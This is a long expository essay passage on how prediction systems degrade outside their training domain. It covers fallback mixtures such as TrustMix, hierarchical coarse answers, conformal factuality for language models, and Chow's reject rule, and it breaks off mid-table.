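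| Times the context occurred | Different words that followed it | Weight on the shorter context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.505 |

An unseen context therefore has no influence, but a context seen once has some. Suppose "bitten by a" occurred once, followed by "dog". Raw frequencies would make "dog" certain to come next. The interpolated model gives "dog" a probability of 0.25 from this observation, plus three quarters of its probability after the shorter context "by a". "Viper" gets three quarters of its probability after "by a", so it remains possible.

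The last two rows show that the variety of words following a context matters as well as the amount of data. If 99 occurrences of a context were followed by 99 different words, the context has not been much help in predicting the next word, so the model relies more on the shorter context.

The same formula then applies to u′, and so on until no context remains. At that point the model combines the overall frequency of each word with a uniform distribution that gives all 17,964 words the same probability. The hierarchy runs from knowledge of a specific phrase to total ignorance, so the model can always assign a probability to each word.

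In Teh's experiments, the model predicted text better than interpolated Kneser-Ney, one of the best methods of the time, and about as well as a modified version of that method. He also showed that interpolated Kneser-Ney approximates his model, which gives a principled explanation for its success. Neural networks have since replaced n-gram models in most uses, but the formula still clearly shows how a system can rely more on specialised knowledge when it has more evidence for it.

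Counting can mislead when a combination is missing from the data because it is wrong. "Does she" and "she goes" are both common, but "does she goes" is ungrammatical. A model that backs off from "does she" to "she" will give "goes" too much probability.

A more serious problem is that a familiar context can occur in an unfamiliar domain. In a model's training set of legal reports, the words "the court" may occur thousands of times, so the model relies heavily on what usually follows them. When applied to tennis reports, it will still predict words like "ruled" or "adjourned", because the count is still high and the formula has no term for the change of subject.

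Counts are also no use for photographs. Two photographs almost never have exactly the same pixels, so nearly every new one has a count of zero. A program that identifies snakes needs instead to measure how similar a new photograph is to those in its training data.

### TrustMix

Teh returned to the problem twenty years later with two colleagues at Oxford. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a method for adding a fallback to a neural network without retraining it. They separate the question of when to trust the network from the question of what to predict otherwise. For each input x, their method combines two probability distributions over the possible answers y:

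p(y | x) = T(x) × p_model(y | x) + [1 − T(x)] × p_fallback(y | x)

The weight T, called the gate, is between 0 and 1 and depends on a deviation score, D, which estimates how far an input lies from the training cases. The gate can only fall as D rises, and it approaches zero as D grows without limit. The prediction is therefore almost entirely the fallback when an input is very far from the training cases.

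This guarantee matters because a neural network can otherwise give extreme answers far from its training data. A common type of network tends to continue the last trend in a straight line indefinitely. Some networks drift towards a constant answer unaided, but not necessarily one the engineers chose.

The default deviation score is the Mahalanobis distance. A neural network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, or features, before it produces an answer. Let z be this list for a new photograph, μ the average list over the training set, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Then:

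D(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared version of the distance, which Ziomek and his co-authors use. It counts a difference as large if it is unusual for the training data. Suppose the only two features are a snake's length and weight, each with a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 because longer snakes are usually heavier. A snake one standard deviation above average on both scores about 1.05. A snake one standard deviation above average in length and one below in weight scores 20, because the combination is unusual even though neither measurement is unusual by itself.

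The distance is calculated as if the training cases formed a single cloud around one average. If the twenty island species form separate clusters, a foreign snake might fall between them and still have a low score. For deeper networks, the researchers average the distance over features from several layers, which they found gives a better signal.

A very small neural network, g, converts the score into the gate:

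T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^g(D(x)))

The weights in g are all positive and its internal functions never decrease, so raising D never lowers g. This ensures that T never rises with distance. When g is 0, T is 0.5.

### Learning the gate without foreign cases

TrustMix fits the gate using only a validation set of ordinary cases that the network did not see in training, so engineers don't need examples from outside the domain. Some of these cases are less typical than others. For example, an island snake in a strange position may have a much higher score than one photographed from above. If the network is less reliable on the stranger cases, the fitting procedure can learn how quickly to reduce T.

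The procedure chooses T for each deviation score to maximise the probability that the combined prediction gives to the correct answers. Lowering T improves predictions where the network is wrong but worsens them where it is right. All cases with the same score get the same T, so each value is a compromise between these effects.

To test whether the unusual cases were responsible for performance outside the domain, the researchers removed part of the validation set before fitting. Removing the highest-scoring cases usually harmed this performance much more than removing the same number at random. Above the highest scores in the validation set, however, the gate's behaviour depends on the shape of g and cannot be checked against the data. TrustMix guarantees that T will eventually approach zero, but not that it will do so soon enough.

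### Why uncertainty peaks in the middle

A worked case shows what the combination does to a numerical prediction. Suppose a program predicts how many days a snakebite patient will stay in hospital. For one patient, the specialised model predicts a mean of 10 days with a standard deviation of 1. The fallback, which describes snakebite patients in general, has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The mean and variance of the mixture are:

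mean = T × 10 + (1 − T) × 4

variance = T × 1² + (1 − T) × 3² + T(1 − T) × (10 − 4)²

| T | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.74 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.63 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 |

The mean moves steadily from 10 to 4, but the standard deviation rises to a maximum of about 3.80 at T = 0.39 and then falls. At that maximum, the combined prediction is less certain than either of the original predictions.

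The last term in the variance explains this. It is large when the two predictions disagree and neither has most of the weight. When T is 0.5, the program gives equal weight to a predicted stay of about 10 days and one of about 4, so the variance includes the difference between them as well as the uncertainty within each. When T is close to 0 or 1, one prediction has most of the weight and the term is small. If both means were 10, the term would be zero and the standard deviation would rise steadily from 1 to 3.

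The mean of 7 days is a compromise between two predictions, and no separate evidence supports it. The specialised model gives a stay of 7 days a very low probability, since that is three standard deviations below its own mean. For numerical predictions, TrustMix also replaces the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance, so the user can no longer see that there were two predictions.

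### Comparison with Gaussian processes

Statisticians already had a method with a fallback, the Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible functions. Its prior gives a mean and standard deviation for every input before any data arrive. An observation changes the prediction at nearby inputs, but its influence declines with distance, and the prediction reverts to the prior far from all the data.

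In a simple example, the prior has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, and there is a single exact observation of 10. How quickly the observation's influence fades depends on the length scale, a parameter for how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar outputs. With the most common choice of Gaussian process, the prediction one length scale from the observation has a mean of 7.64 and a standard deviation of 2.39. At two length scales, the mean is 4.81 and the standard deviation is 2.97. At three, the mean is 4.07 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 3.

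Both methods end up at the same fallback, but the Gaussian process never becomes less certain than its prior, because it assumes a single function whose value is less and less related to the observation. TrustMix has two competing predictions and adds their disagreement to the uncertainty.

A standard Gaussian process takes a lot of computation on a large dataset, which is the main reason to want something similar for neural networks. Without other information, TrustMix falls back on the mean and variance of the network's own predictions on the training set. This resembles the usual prior of a Gaussian process, but it contains very little general knowledge, since it is roughly what someone would predict if they knew which answers were typical but nothing about the case.

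Ziomek and colleagues compared TrustMix with an unmodified network on artificial data, using functions of ten variables drawn from a known Gaussian process. They trained the networks on inputs between −1 and 1 and tested them on inputs between −2 and 2, so the training region was less than a thousandth of the test region by volume. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the actual outcome. The median loss was 18.99 for the unmodified network, 1.44 for TrustMix and 1.39 for the true Gaussian process. The test was favourable because typical values were the same outside the training region as inside it.

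In a second version, values tended to be smaller further out, so TrustMix's default fallback was wrong about the outside region, and TrustMix had a loss of 0.71. With the correct fallback, its loss fell to 0.66, close to the true Gaussian process's 0.64.

### Results on real data

TrustMix's largest improvement on real data was on UTK-Face, a set of face photographs from which a network had to predict a number. On photographs corrupted to create a distribution shift, TrustMix reduced the median loss from 8.36 to 1.57.

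This does not mean the predictions became five times as accurate, because negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Expressing more uncertainty raises the loss a little when the model is right but lowers it a great deal when the model is wrong. In the hospital example, if the patient stays for 10 days, the specialised model alone has a loss of 0.9 and the combined prediction at T = 0.5 has a loss of 2.6. If the patient goes home after 4 days, the specialised model's loss is 18.9, while the combined prediction's is still 2.6.

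Much of the gain on UTK-Face did not require a fallback. A simpler method, which leaves the network's prediction alone and widens its uncertainty as the same deviation score rises, reached a loss of 2.12, about nine tenths of the way from 8.36 to 1.57. But under shift its 95% intervals had an average width of 18.64, compared with 2.70 for TrustMix. The fallback seems to have made the uncertainty more useful by pulling extreme predictions back towards ordinary values. TrustMix's intervals were still too narrow, containing the true value only 83% of the time.

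TrustMix's advantage was smaller in other tests. A network trained to predict ratings from Amazon reviews had a loss of 1.72 on Yelp reviews. TrustMix reduced this to 1.47, and the simpler method reduced it to 1.50. On weather data from new places and seasons, TrustMix cut the loss from 1.64 to 0.24, but a version of an older technique that averages several randomised runs of the network reached 0.26.

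Results for image classification were mixed. Here the method blends the network's raw scores for each class before converting them to probabilities, because blending the probabilities gave worse results inside the domain. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 classes, it reduced one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.29 to 0.19. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it also improved one network's calibration under shift but slightly raised its loss. With another network, ResNet-152, both got worse, with the gap rising from 0.040 to 0.069 and the loss from 3.49 to 3.67.

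The paper's text describes TrustMix as best or tied for best on calibration under shift in every setting, but the ResNet-152 figures contradict this. The other methods in that comparison also worsened the network's calibration under shift, although they improved it on ordinary images, so adjusting confidence inside the domain can evidently worsen calibration outside it.

TrustMix also depends on how well the deviation score predicts error. The rank correlation between score and loss measures this. It is 1 if cases with higher scores always have higher losses and 0 if there is no such tendency. Across nine tasks it ranged from 0.08, for predicting the power of a ship's engine, to 0.49, for UTK-Face. All nine correlations were positive and statistically significant, so the score carries some information, but at 0.08 it is almost useless for judging whether a particular prediction is wrong.

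The other limitation is that the fallback itself can be poor. If a foreign viper is more dangerous than any local snake and its victims need 14 days in hospital, moving from the specialised model's 10 days towards the general average of 4 makes the prediction worse. The prediction also becomes less certain, which helps, but a hospital planning its beds would still do better with the original mean. Ziomek and his co-authors acknowledge that a poor fallback can harm performance under large shifts. They see their method's benefit as making the assumption explicit, so that engineers can examine and change it.

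The default fallback could only make the snake identification program less certain about which of its twenty names to choose. If the foreign viper closely resembled a local one, D would be low and T would stay high, so the program could still give the wrong name with great confidence.

### More than two layers

TrustMix has only two layers, a specialised model and a fallback. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis calls for a whole series of increasingly general ones. The formula can be nested to provide them, by using another mixture as the fallback. What follows is an illustration, not something that Ziomek and his colleagues tested:

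p = T₁ × p₁ + (1 − T₁) × [T₂ × p₂ + (1 − T₂) × p₃]

Suppose p₁ is the model of island snakebites, with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 1; p₂ is a model of viper bites worldwide, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2; and p₃ is the general fallback, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The island and viper models each have their own deviation score and gate. For the snake from the container, the gates might be T₁ = 0.2 for the island model and T₂ = 0.75 for the viper model.

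The island model then has a weight of 0.2, the viper model 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the general fallback 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The combined prediction has a mean of 7 days and a standard deviation of 2.83. Without the middle layer, the same value of T₁ gave a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 3.63. The extra layer makes the prediction more certain because the program no longer falls back directly from island snakes to snakebites in general.

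Teh's language model has the same structure, with counts in place of distances. A default hierarchy is close to the extreme case where every gate is fully open or fully closed. In all these schemes, someone has to decide the order of the layers. Dropping the earliest word first is reasonable for language, but it is less obvious whether a bite from a foreign viper has more in common with other viper bites or with other bites treated at the same hospital.

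Each added gate also needs its own validation data. The island hospital can fit T₁ from its own records, but to fit T₂ it would need records of viper bites from elsewhere. If T₂ is too high, the program will apply the viper model to snakes that are not vipers, and the middle layer will have added a new source of high-confidence errors.

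## The view that a system should answer less precisely

On this view, a system with nothing better to fall back on should give a less specific answer when a case lies outside its domain, so that the answer stays true. The program that identifies island snakes would answer "viper" for the snake from the shipping container, and a medical program might name a family of diseases instead of a single disease. A system that does this needs a set of broader answers to choose from and a reliable way to work out how broad the answer must be.

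### Variable precision logic

Michalski and Winston gave an early formal treatment of this idea in *Variable Precision Logic* (1985), which concerns programs that must reason with incomplete information or too little time. They divided the precision of a conclusion into its specificity and the certainty of belief in it, and dealt mainly with certainty.

Censored production rules have the form "if A then B unless C", where C is an exception, or censor, that seldom holds. A program that is short of time can ignore the censor and check it later if time allows.

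Suppose the island hospital has the rule "if a snake has a broad head, it is a viper, unless its pupils are round". About 5% of the broad-headed snakes that people bring in are the harmless mimic with round pupils. A nurse who doesn't look at the eyes can be 95% certain that a broad-headed snake is a viper. If she sees slit pupils, she can be fully certain, and if she sees round pupils, she can rule a viper out. The rule carries two certainties, 0.95 for when nobody has checked the exception and 1 for when the exception is known to be false. A review of the journal version, *Variable precision logic* (1986), points out that a rule can also have more than one exception, which makes small repairs easy. If the hospital discovers a second mimic, it can add another "unless".

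The 95% is an average over the snakes the hospital usually sees. If a wet year raises the mimic's share to 20%, a nurse who skips the check will be right only 80% of the time, but the rule will still give 95%.

*Implementation of and Experiments with a Variable Precision Logic Inference System* (Haddawy, 1986) describes a program that reasons under a deadline. In one example, a self-driving car must work out whether it can stop before it hits an obstacle. The main rule is that it can stop if its speed is not high for the distance, unless the road or the brakes are in poor condition. The program gives each conclusion a minimum and a maximum probability, so total ignorance is a range from 0 to 1. It also records how long it takes to check exceptions to different depths, and it uses the greatest depth that fits the deadline.

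In Haddawy's test run, the car is at a construction site and pebbles are probably hitting its underside.

| Time allowed | Does the program work out the road's condition? | Probability that the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Yes | 0 to 0.45 |
| 0.05 seconds | No | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.03 seconds | No | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.01 seconds | No | No answer |

With a full second, the program infers from the site and the pebbles that there is gravel on the road, which lowers the maximum to 0.45. The minimum is 0 because the program has no information about the brakes. With less time, it uses the figure for unchecked exceptions.

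The hurried answer is narrower than the careful one, and the two ranges do not overlap. Skipping the exceptions made the program less reliable but no less certain. Its default figure was presumably reasonable for ordinary roads, but gravel is common at construction sites. Ignoring exceptions is safe only while they stay as rare as usual, and there is no reason to expect that outside the system's domain.

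Haddawy wrote that the trade-off between certainty and specificity remained to be explored. A later extension, hierarchical censored production rules, dealt with specificity by linking each rule to a more general one and to more specific ones. A program that had concluded "viper" could stop there or go on to the rules for individual species. A designer still has to decide how far down the hierarchy the program should go.

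### Choosing a level in a hierarchy

*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of how precisely to answer as an optimisation problem for programs that recognise objects in photographs. It arranges the possible answers in a hierarchy, so that a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and, at the top, an "entity". It counts an answer as correct if it is the true class or any category above it.

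A program could then reach 100% accuracy by calling everything an entity. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues gave each correct answer a reward for how much it narrows things down. If there are N classes at the bottom of the hierarchy and n(v) of them fall under category v, the reward in bits is:

r(v) = log₂ N − log₂ n(v)

A wrong answer earns nothing. The aim is to maximise the average reward while keeping accuracy at or above a target.

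A program that can diagnose 16 diseases might give one patient a probability of 0.55 for disease A, 0.30 for disease B in the same family, and a total of 0.15 for diseases outside the family. If the target is 0.80, the obvious method is to give the most specific answer with at least that probability. Disease A falls short, but the family has a probability of 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, so the program names only the family.

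Deng and colleagues used this rule as a baseline for comparison. Their own algorithm, DARTS, adds a constant λ to every reward and chooses the category with the highest value of:

[r(v) + λ] × P(v | x)

Suppose the family contains four of the 16 diseases, and the tests have ruled out two of those four. Naming disease A then provides 4 bits of information, naming the family provides 2 bits, and answering "one of the 16 diseases" provides none.

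| λ | Score for disease A | Score for the family | Score for "one of the 16" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0 | Disease A |
| 3 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 3 | The family |
| 12 | 8.80 | 11.90 | 12 | One of the 16 |

As λ rises, the probability of being right matters more relative to differences in reward, so the program chooses answers higher in the hierarchy. DARTS searches for the value of λ at which accuracy on a validation set just meets the target. Deng and colleagues proved that this gives the highest possible reward if the probabilities vary smoothly enough from case to case.

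The two methods can give different answers for the same patient. Suppose the program also diagnoses nine other patients, and gives one disease a probability of 0.90 for each of them. If it names a single disease for each of the ten, its expected accuracy is (9 × 0.90 + 0.55) / 10, or 86.5%. That exceeds the target, so DARTS leaves λ at 0 and names disease A. Because the target is an average, the nine more certain diagnoses offset the doubtful one. This is sensible for sorting photographs, but a doctor told that the program is "at least 80% accurate" would probably assume that the figure applied to her patient.

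DARTS uses the probabilities from an existing classifier without retraining it. On image collections with 57 to 7,404 bottom-level classes, Deng and colleagues found large improvements over simpler methods. At the time, the best programs chose correctly among 10,000 categories only 16.7% of the time, so vaguer answers had plenty of room to help. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) addressed the same problem without DARTS's optimisation procedure.

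### How people choose

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. Yaniv and Foster proposed that the precision, or "graininess", of a judgment is a compromise between accuracy and informativeness. For example, an estimate that a city has between 10,000 and 10 million inhabitants is almost certain to be right, but a listener might prefer "900,000 to a million" even if the true figure turned out to be 1.05 million.

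Morris Goldsmith and Asher Koriat applied this idea to memory. A witness who is unsure that a car drove past at 4:10 can say it was "in the late afternoon". In their original account, people give the most precise answer that meets their own standard of confidence. This is essentially the 80% rule for the patient above.

Ackerman and Goldsmith revised this account in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) by adding a minimum standard of informativeness. Someone who knows too little cannot meet both this standard and the standard of confidence, because any answer vague enough to be confident in would be too uninformative. Participants in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could choose any level of detail. When they were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid the conflict.

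These results complicate the idea that programs should copy the way human performance declines. When people knew little, they tended to keep their answers precise at the expense of accuracy, which is the opposite of what this view recommends.

### Language models and levels of detail

Language models can have the same fault. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. Each answer had the correct year but was wrong because it added a day and month.

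Standard tests compare a model's answer with a single level of detail, so they cannot credit a correct but less precise answer, such as the year alone. Yona and colleagues therefore built a set of 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each, from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them, and its informativeness score falls exponentially with each step towards the coarsest. A language model generated the coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata. In a manual check of 358 answers, all were true, although some were trivial or no coarser than the one before.

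They also proposed a method called DRAG, which samples several answers from a model and then uses a language model to extract what they have in common. For Bils, that would be "1958". They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. With the medium-sized model, ordinary decoding got 50% of the questions wrong, and every alternative they tried reduced this to 35–37%. Methods that prompted the model to admit ignorance did so by leaving as many as 20% of questions unanswered. DRAG left only 7% unanswered, and 20% of its answers were correct at a coarser level, compared with about 5% for the other methods.

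By subtraction, DRAG gave a correct answer at the finest level for about 37% of questions, compared with roughly 45% for ordinary decoding, so some of its coarse answers must have replaced specific ones that were right.

The result most relevant to graceful degradation came when Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. At the finest level of detail, accuracy fell steeply as subjects became more obscure, but with coarser answers allowed, DRAG's accuracy levelled off. The models still seemed to have some information about little-known people, only in less detail. However, coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model that has never encountered a person with a Russian-sounding name can answer "Russia" and will often be right, so part of the levelling off may be guesswork.

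Since PaLM 2 (2023), researchers have given more attention to the opposite fault, answers that are true but needlessly vague. *InFact* (2025) aims to align models towards more informative correct answers, such as the name of the hospital where Barack Obama was born rather than "United States". *Granuscore* (2026) introduces a way to measure how coarse a text is without a list of acceptable answers. In tests of six language models on four sets of questions, it found consistent differences in granularity between the questions, the reference answers and the models' outputs. Such a measure could help evaluators notice when a model has become more accurate only by becoming vaguer.

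### Dropping doubtful claims

DRAG does not guarantee how often its answers will be right. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) obtained such a guarantee using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a threshold so that new cases meet a chosen target.

One method splits a model's answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For example, it can sample five more answers to the same question and count how many support the claim. It then removes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer. This is another form of back-off, since the new answer contains fewer claims.

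To set the threshold, engineers need n calibration questions for which people have checked every claim. For each question, they find the lowest threshold at which everything left in the answer is true and stays true if the threshold rises further. They sort these n values from lowest to highest and use the value at position k, where α is the error rate they will accept:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

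With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.2, k is 80. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the chosen threshold removes everything false from the answer.

This argument holds even if the confidence scores are poor. The threshold will then be high and most answers will lose most of their content, but they will be free of error just as often. The argument does assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order.

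Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections and checking the claims by hand. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if all its claims are correct.

| Type of question | Correct before | Correct after | Share of claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions put to Google | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
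| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The program removed the date of birth and a claim about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. It removed everything from a biography of a Colombian high jumper and recommended a search engine instead. When GPT-4 made a mistake in one of three terms in a problem about powers of i, the square root of −1, the program removed that step and left the user to work it out.

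Removing a claim is riskier in a chain of reasoning than in a biography, because later steps may depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must be coherent as well as factual.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration questions. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Accuracy matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An organisation that calibrates once on 25 questions and aims for 80% accuracy could easily end up with 70%.

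### Rewriting a claim more vaguely

When a model's answer is a single fact, such as "Kyiv", a filter that drops claims can only keep the answer or delete it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, instead rewrite the answer to be less precise.

The method samples 100 answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and starts with the most common group. It then adds other groups, those closest in meaning first, to form larger and larger sets, and a language model writes a claim that describes each set. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because 2019 and 2020 are easier to describe together in a natural phrase. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims widened from Kyiv to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to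 one anywhere in Ukraine.

A statistical test on calibration questions determines how many of the 100 answers the claim must cover. The resulting guarantee combines an error limit with a confidence level. For example, an engineer might ask for at least 90% confidence that the error rate will not exceed 30%. This is stricter than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets.

Jiang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, a small model, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. They used half the questions for calibration and half for testing. As the claims became vaguer, more of them were correct. Accuracy on the test half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to the bottom of it, so the claims were not much vaguer than they had to be. The results were similar on 4,289 questions from Google searches. When the researchers simply told the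 model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

The researchers report that a small model using their approach was more accurate than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2% on SimpleQA. The small model gave vaguer answers, and they had changed the grading so that it did not penalise vagueness. Its higher accuracy therefore does not mean that it contained more knowledge.

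### What happens to the guarantees outside the domain

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Deng and colleagues chose λ using images from the same collection as their test images. Jiang and colleagues assume that cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and they tested their guarantee on random splits. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold if the inputs change drastically.

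A change in the mixture of cases can be enough to push accuracy below the target. Suppose 80% of a hospital's calibration cases are common diseases, for which 90% of the program's answers are true, and 20% are rare diseases, for which 40% are true. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, which meets the target. If an outbreak raises the share of rare diseases to half, accuracy falls to 65%, although the program is no worse at diagnosing either kind.

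Statisticians have methods for some shifts of this sort, such as giving extra weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest that their method could use such work. But reweighting requires at least some similar cases, and the island hospital has no records of bites from foreign vipers.

Confidence scores can also fail in a new domain. If a model names the same local viper in all five extra samples, that claim gets the highest possible score and stays in the answer unless the threshold removes every claim. The method makes answers vaguer when the samples disagree, but a model can be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar case.

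There is a little evidence that the benefit of training a model to answer less precisely partly carries over to new material. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on their rewritten answers to factual questions, then had it rewrite claims from biographies, a kind of text absent from its training data. The rewritten claims were more accurate than the originals, and accuracy rose further when the researchers asked for greater certainty. The statistical guarantee did not carry over, because nobody had calibrated the rewriter on biographies.

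A designer could require the system to give broader answers as a deviation score rises, much as TrustMix widens its numerical predictions. This would at least change the answers in the right direction, but the designer would have no data from outside the domain for deciding how much broader they should be.

### When a vague answer is no use

A true answer may be too vague to be useful. When Jiang and colleagues asked their rewriter for high confidence in the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it replaced the date with "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The lower setting gave only the year, which was much more useful.

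Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, measured the value of a program's result by the expected value of the best action available to the user, and counted the drawbacks of delay and obscure reasoning separately. By this standard, the value of a less precise answer depends on what the user can do with it.

Suppose the patient with a 55% chance of disease A and a 30% chance of disease B could be given one of three drugs. One always cures A and does nothing for B, another always cures B and does nothing for A, and a broad drug cures 80% of patients with any disease in the family. The drug for A has a 55% chance of working, the drug for B has a 30% chance, and the broad drug has a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.80). The doctor should use the broad drug, and she needs only the name of the family to choose it.

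If the broad drug does not exist, she has to choose between the other two, and she can't tell from the family's name which is more likely to work. The program discarded this information when it moved up the hierarchy. A better output here would be "probably this family, and within it A is nearly twice as likely as B".

Jiang and colleagues reasonably object to adding probabilities. People interpret words like "likely" differently, and "an 80% chance" may describe the model's confidence rather than how often such answers are right. A plain but broader statement is easier to use. That is a good reason to lead with it, but it does not seem enough to justify hiding the rest from a doctor who has to choose a drug.

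Designers can also make the system consider usefulness when it chooses how precisely to answer. The reward in DARTS is based on how many classes an answer excludes, which has no particular connection to treatment. Deng and colleagues note that their algorithm accepts any non-negative reward, so a hospital could give a high reward to any category whose members all need the same drug.

### When the hierarchy is wrong

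Moving to a broader category makes an answer safer only if the truth lies within that category. DARTS takes its hierarchy as given. If similar-looking classes are in different branches, the program may have to answer much more vaguely than the evidence requires. Suppose diseases A and C have nearly the same symptoms but belong to different families, and the program gives them probabilities of 50% and 45%. Neither family reaches 80%, so the program can only answer "one of the 16 diseases", even though "A or C" has a probability of 95%.

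Outside its domain, a program that uses a hierarchy can also give an answer that is both coarse and false. The Australian death adder has a broad head and a thick body and looks very much like a viper, but it belongs to the same family as cobras. If one arrived in a shipping container, the island program might answer "viper" with 75% certainty, just as it did for the foreign viper. That answer would be wrong, and an antivenom made for vipers would probably not work.

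Jiang and colleagues build the categories from a model's own answers, which avoids the need for a fixed hierarchy. This does not solve the problem, because if all the answers are wrong, a broader answer based on them is likely to be wrong too. If all 100 sampled answers name some kind of viper, the natural summary is "a viper", even when the snake is not one.

Even the broadest answer in the hierarchy may be false. In the photograph collections, that answer is "entity", which covers anything a camera can record, so a program can always be right if it answers broadly enough. The snake program's broadest answer is "one of the island's twenty species", which is false for every foreign snake. Its designers would have to add a broader answer, such as "a snake", that includes species the program has no name for. They would also need a way for the program to choose that answer, since its probabilities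 cover only the local species.

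## The view that a system should recognise the edge and stop

The main reason for wanting expert systems to abstain outside their domain is that users may act on a wrong answer instead of seeking help elsewhere. A doctor who tells a patient that his problem is outside her field leaves him untreated, but he knows that he needs another doctor. If she guesses wrongly, he may take the wrong drug. The island hospital has no expert on foreign vipers, but its doctor can telephone one, and is more likely to do so if the program does not name the snake. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" had the same advantage over its advice on cholera.

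Abstaining also requires less of a system than the alternatives. A fallback needs general knowledge that applies to the foreign case, and a broader answer needs a category that includes the correct answer. The warning "This program cannot identify the snake" is true of every foreign snake, including the death adder that the program would otherwise call a viper. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) counts such a warning as a form of graceful degradation. Dymond imagines a drone that surveys a coast after a tsunami, tells its operator when the images are outside its expertise, and recommends that people catalogue that area by hand.

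A refusal still takes a specialist's time and delays treatment. A program that refused every case would make no mistakes but would be useless to the hospital.

### The reject rule

Suppose that a wrong identification costs the hospital 100, in whatever units it uses for harm, and that a referral to the specialist costs 10. A correct identification costs nothing. If p is the probability that the program's answer is right, then:

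expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × 100

expected cost of referring = 10

Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × 100 is less than 10, which means when p is greater than 0.9. More generally, if an error costs E and a referral costs R, the program should answer only if:

p > 1 − R/E

This is Chow's reject rule. The threshold depends on the specialist who takes the referral as well as on the program. If the specialist is asleep and the patient would have to wait until morning, the penalty for a referral might be 60, and the threshold drops to 0.4. The program should then answer many cases it would refer during the day, even though it is no better at identifying snakes at night. If the penalty for a referral is the same as for an error, the program should never refer.

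In practice, calling a viper harmless is a worse error than confusing two vipers that need the same antivenom. The hospital can account for such differences by comparing the expected loss from each possible answer with the loss from a referral, but the simple version is enough to show that the rule needs a trustworthy value of p.

### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows what a program gains by abstaining. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Engineers plot the curve by raising the confidence threshold in steps and recording both figures.

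Suppose the snake program identifies 1,000 local snakes, giving 500 answers at 99% confidence, 300 at 95%, 100 at 80% and 100 at 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, so these groups contain 5, 15, 20 and 40 errors.

| Lowest confidence at which the program answers | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1.0% | 5,500 |
| 95% | 80% | 2.5% | 4,000 |
| 80% | 90% | 4.4% | 5,000 |
| 60% | 100% | 8.0% | 8,000 |

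The cheapest policy is to answer at 95% and above and refer the rest, as the reject rule requires. It costs 4,000, compared with 10,000 for sending every case to the specialist.

Suppose we now add 100 foreign vipers and the program gets them all wrong, with the same spread of confidence as for local snakes (50 at 99%, 30 at 95%, and 10 at each of the lower levels).

| Lowest confidence at which the program answers | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
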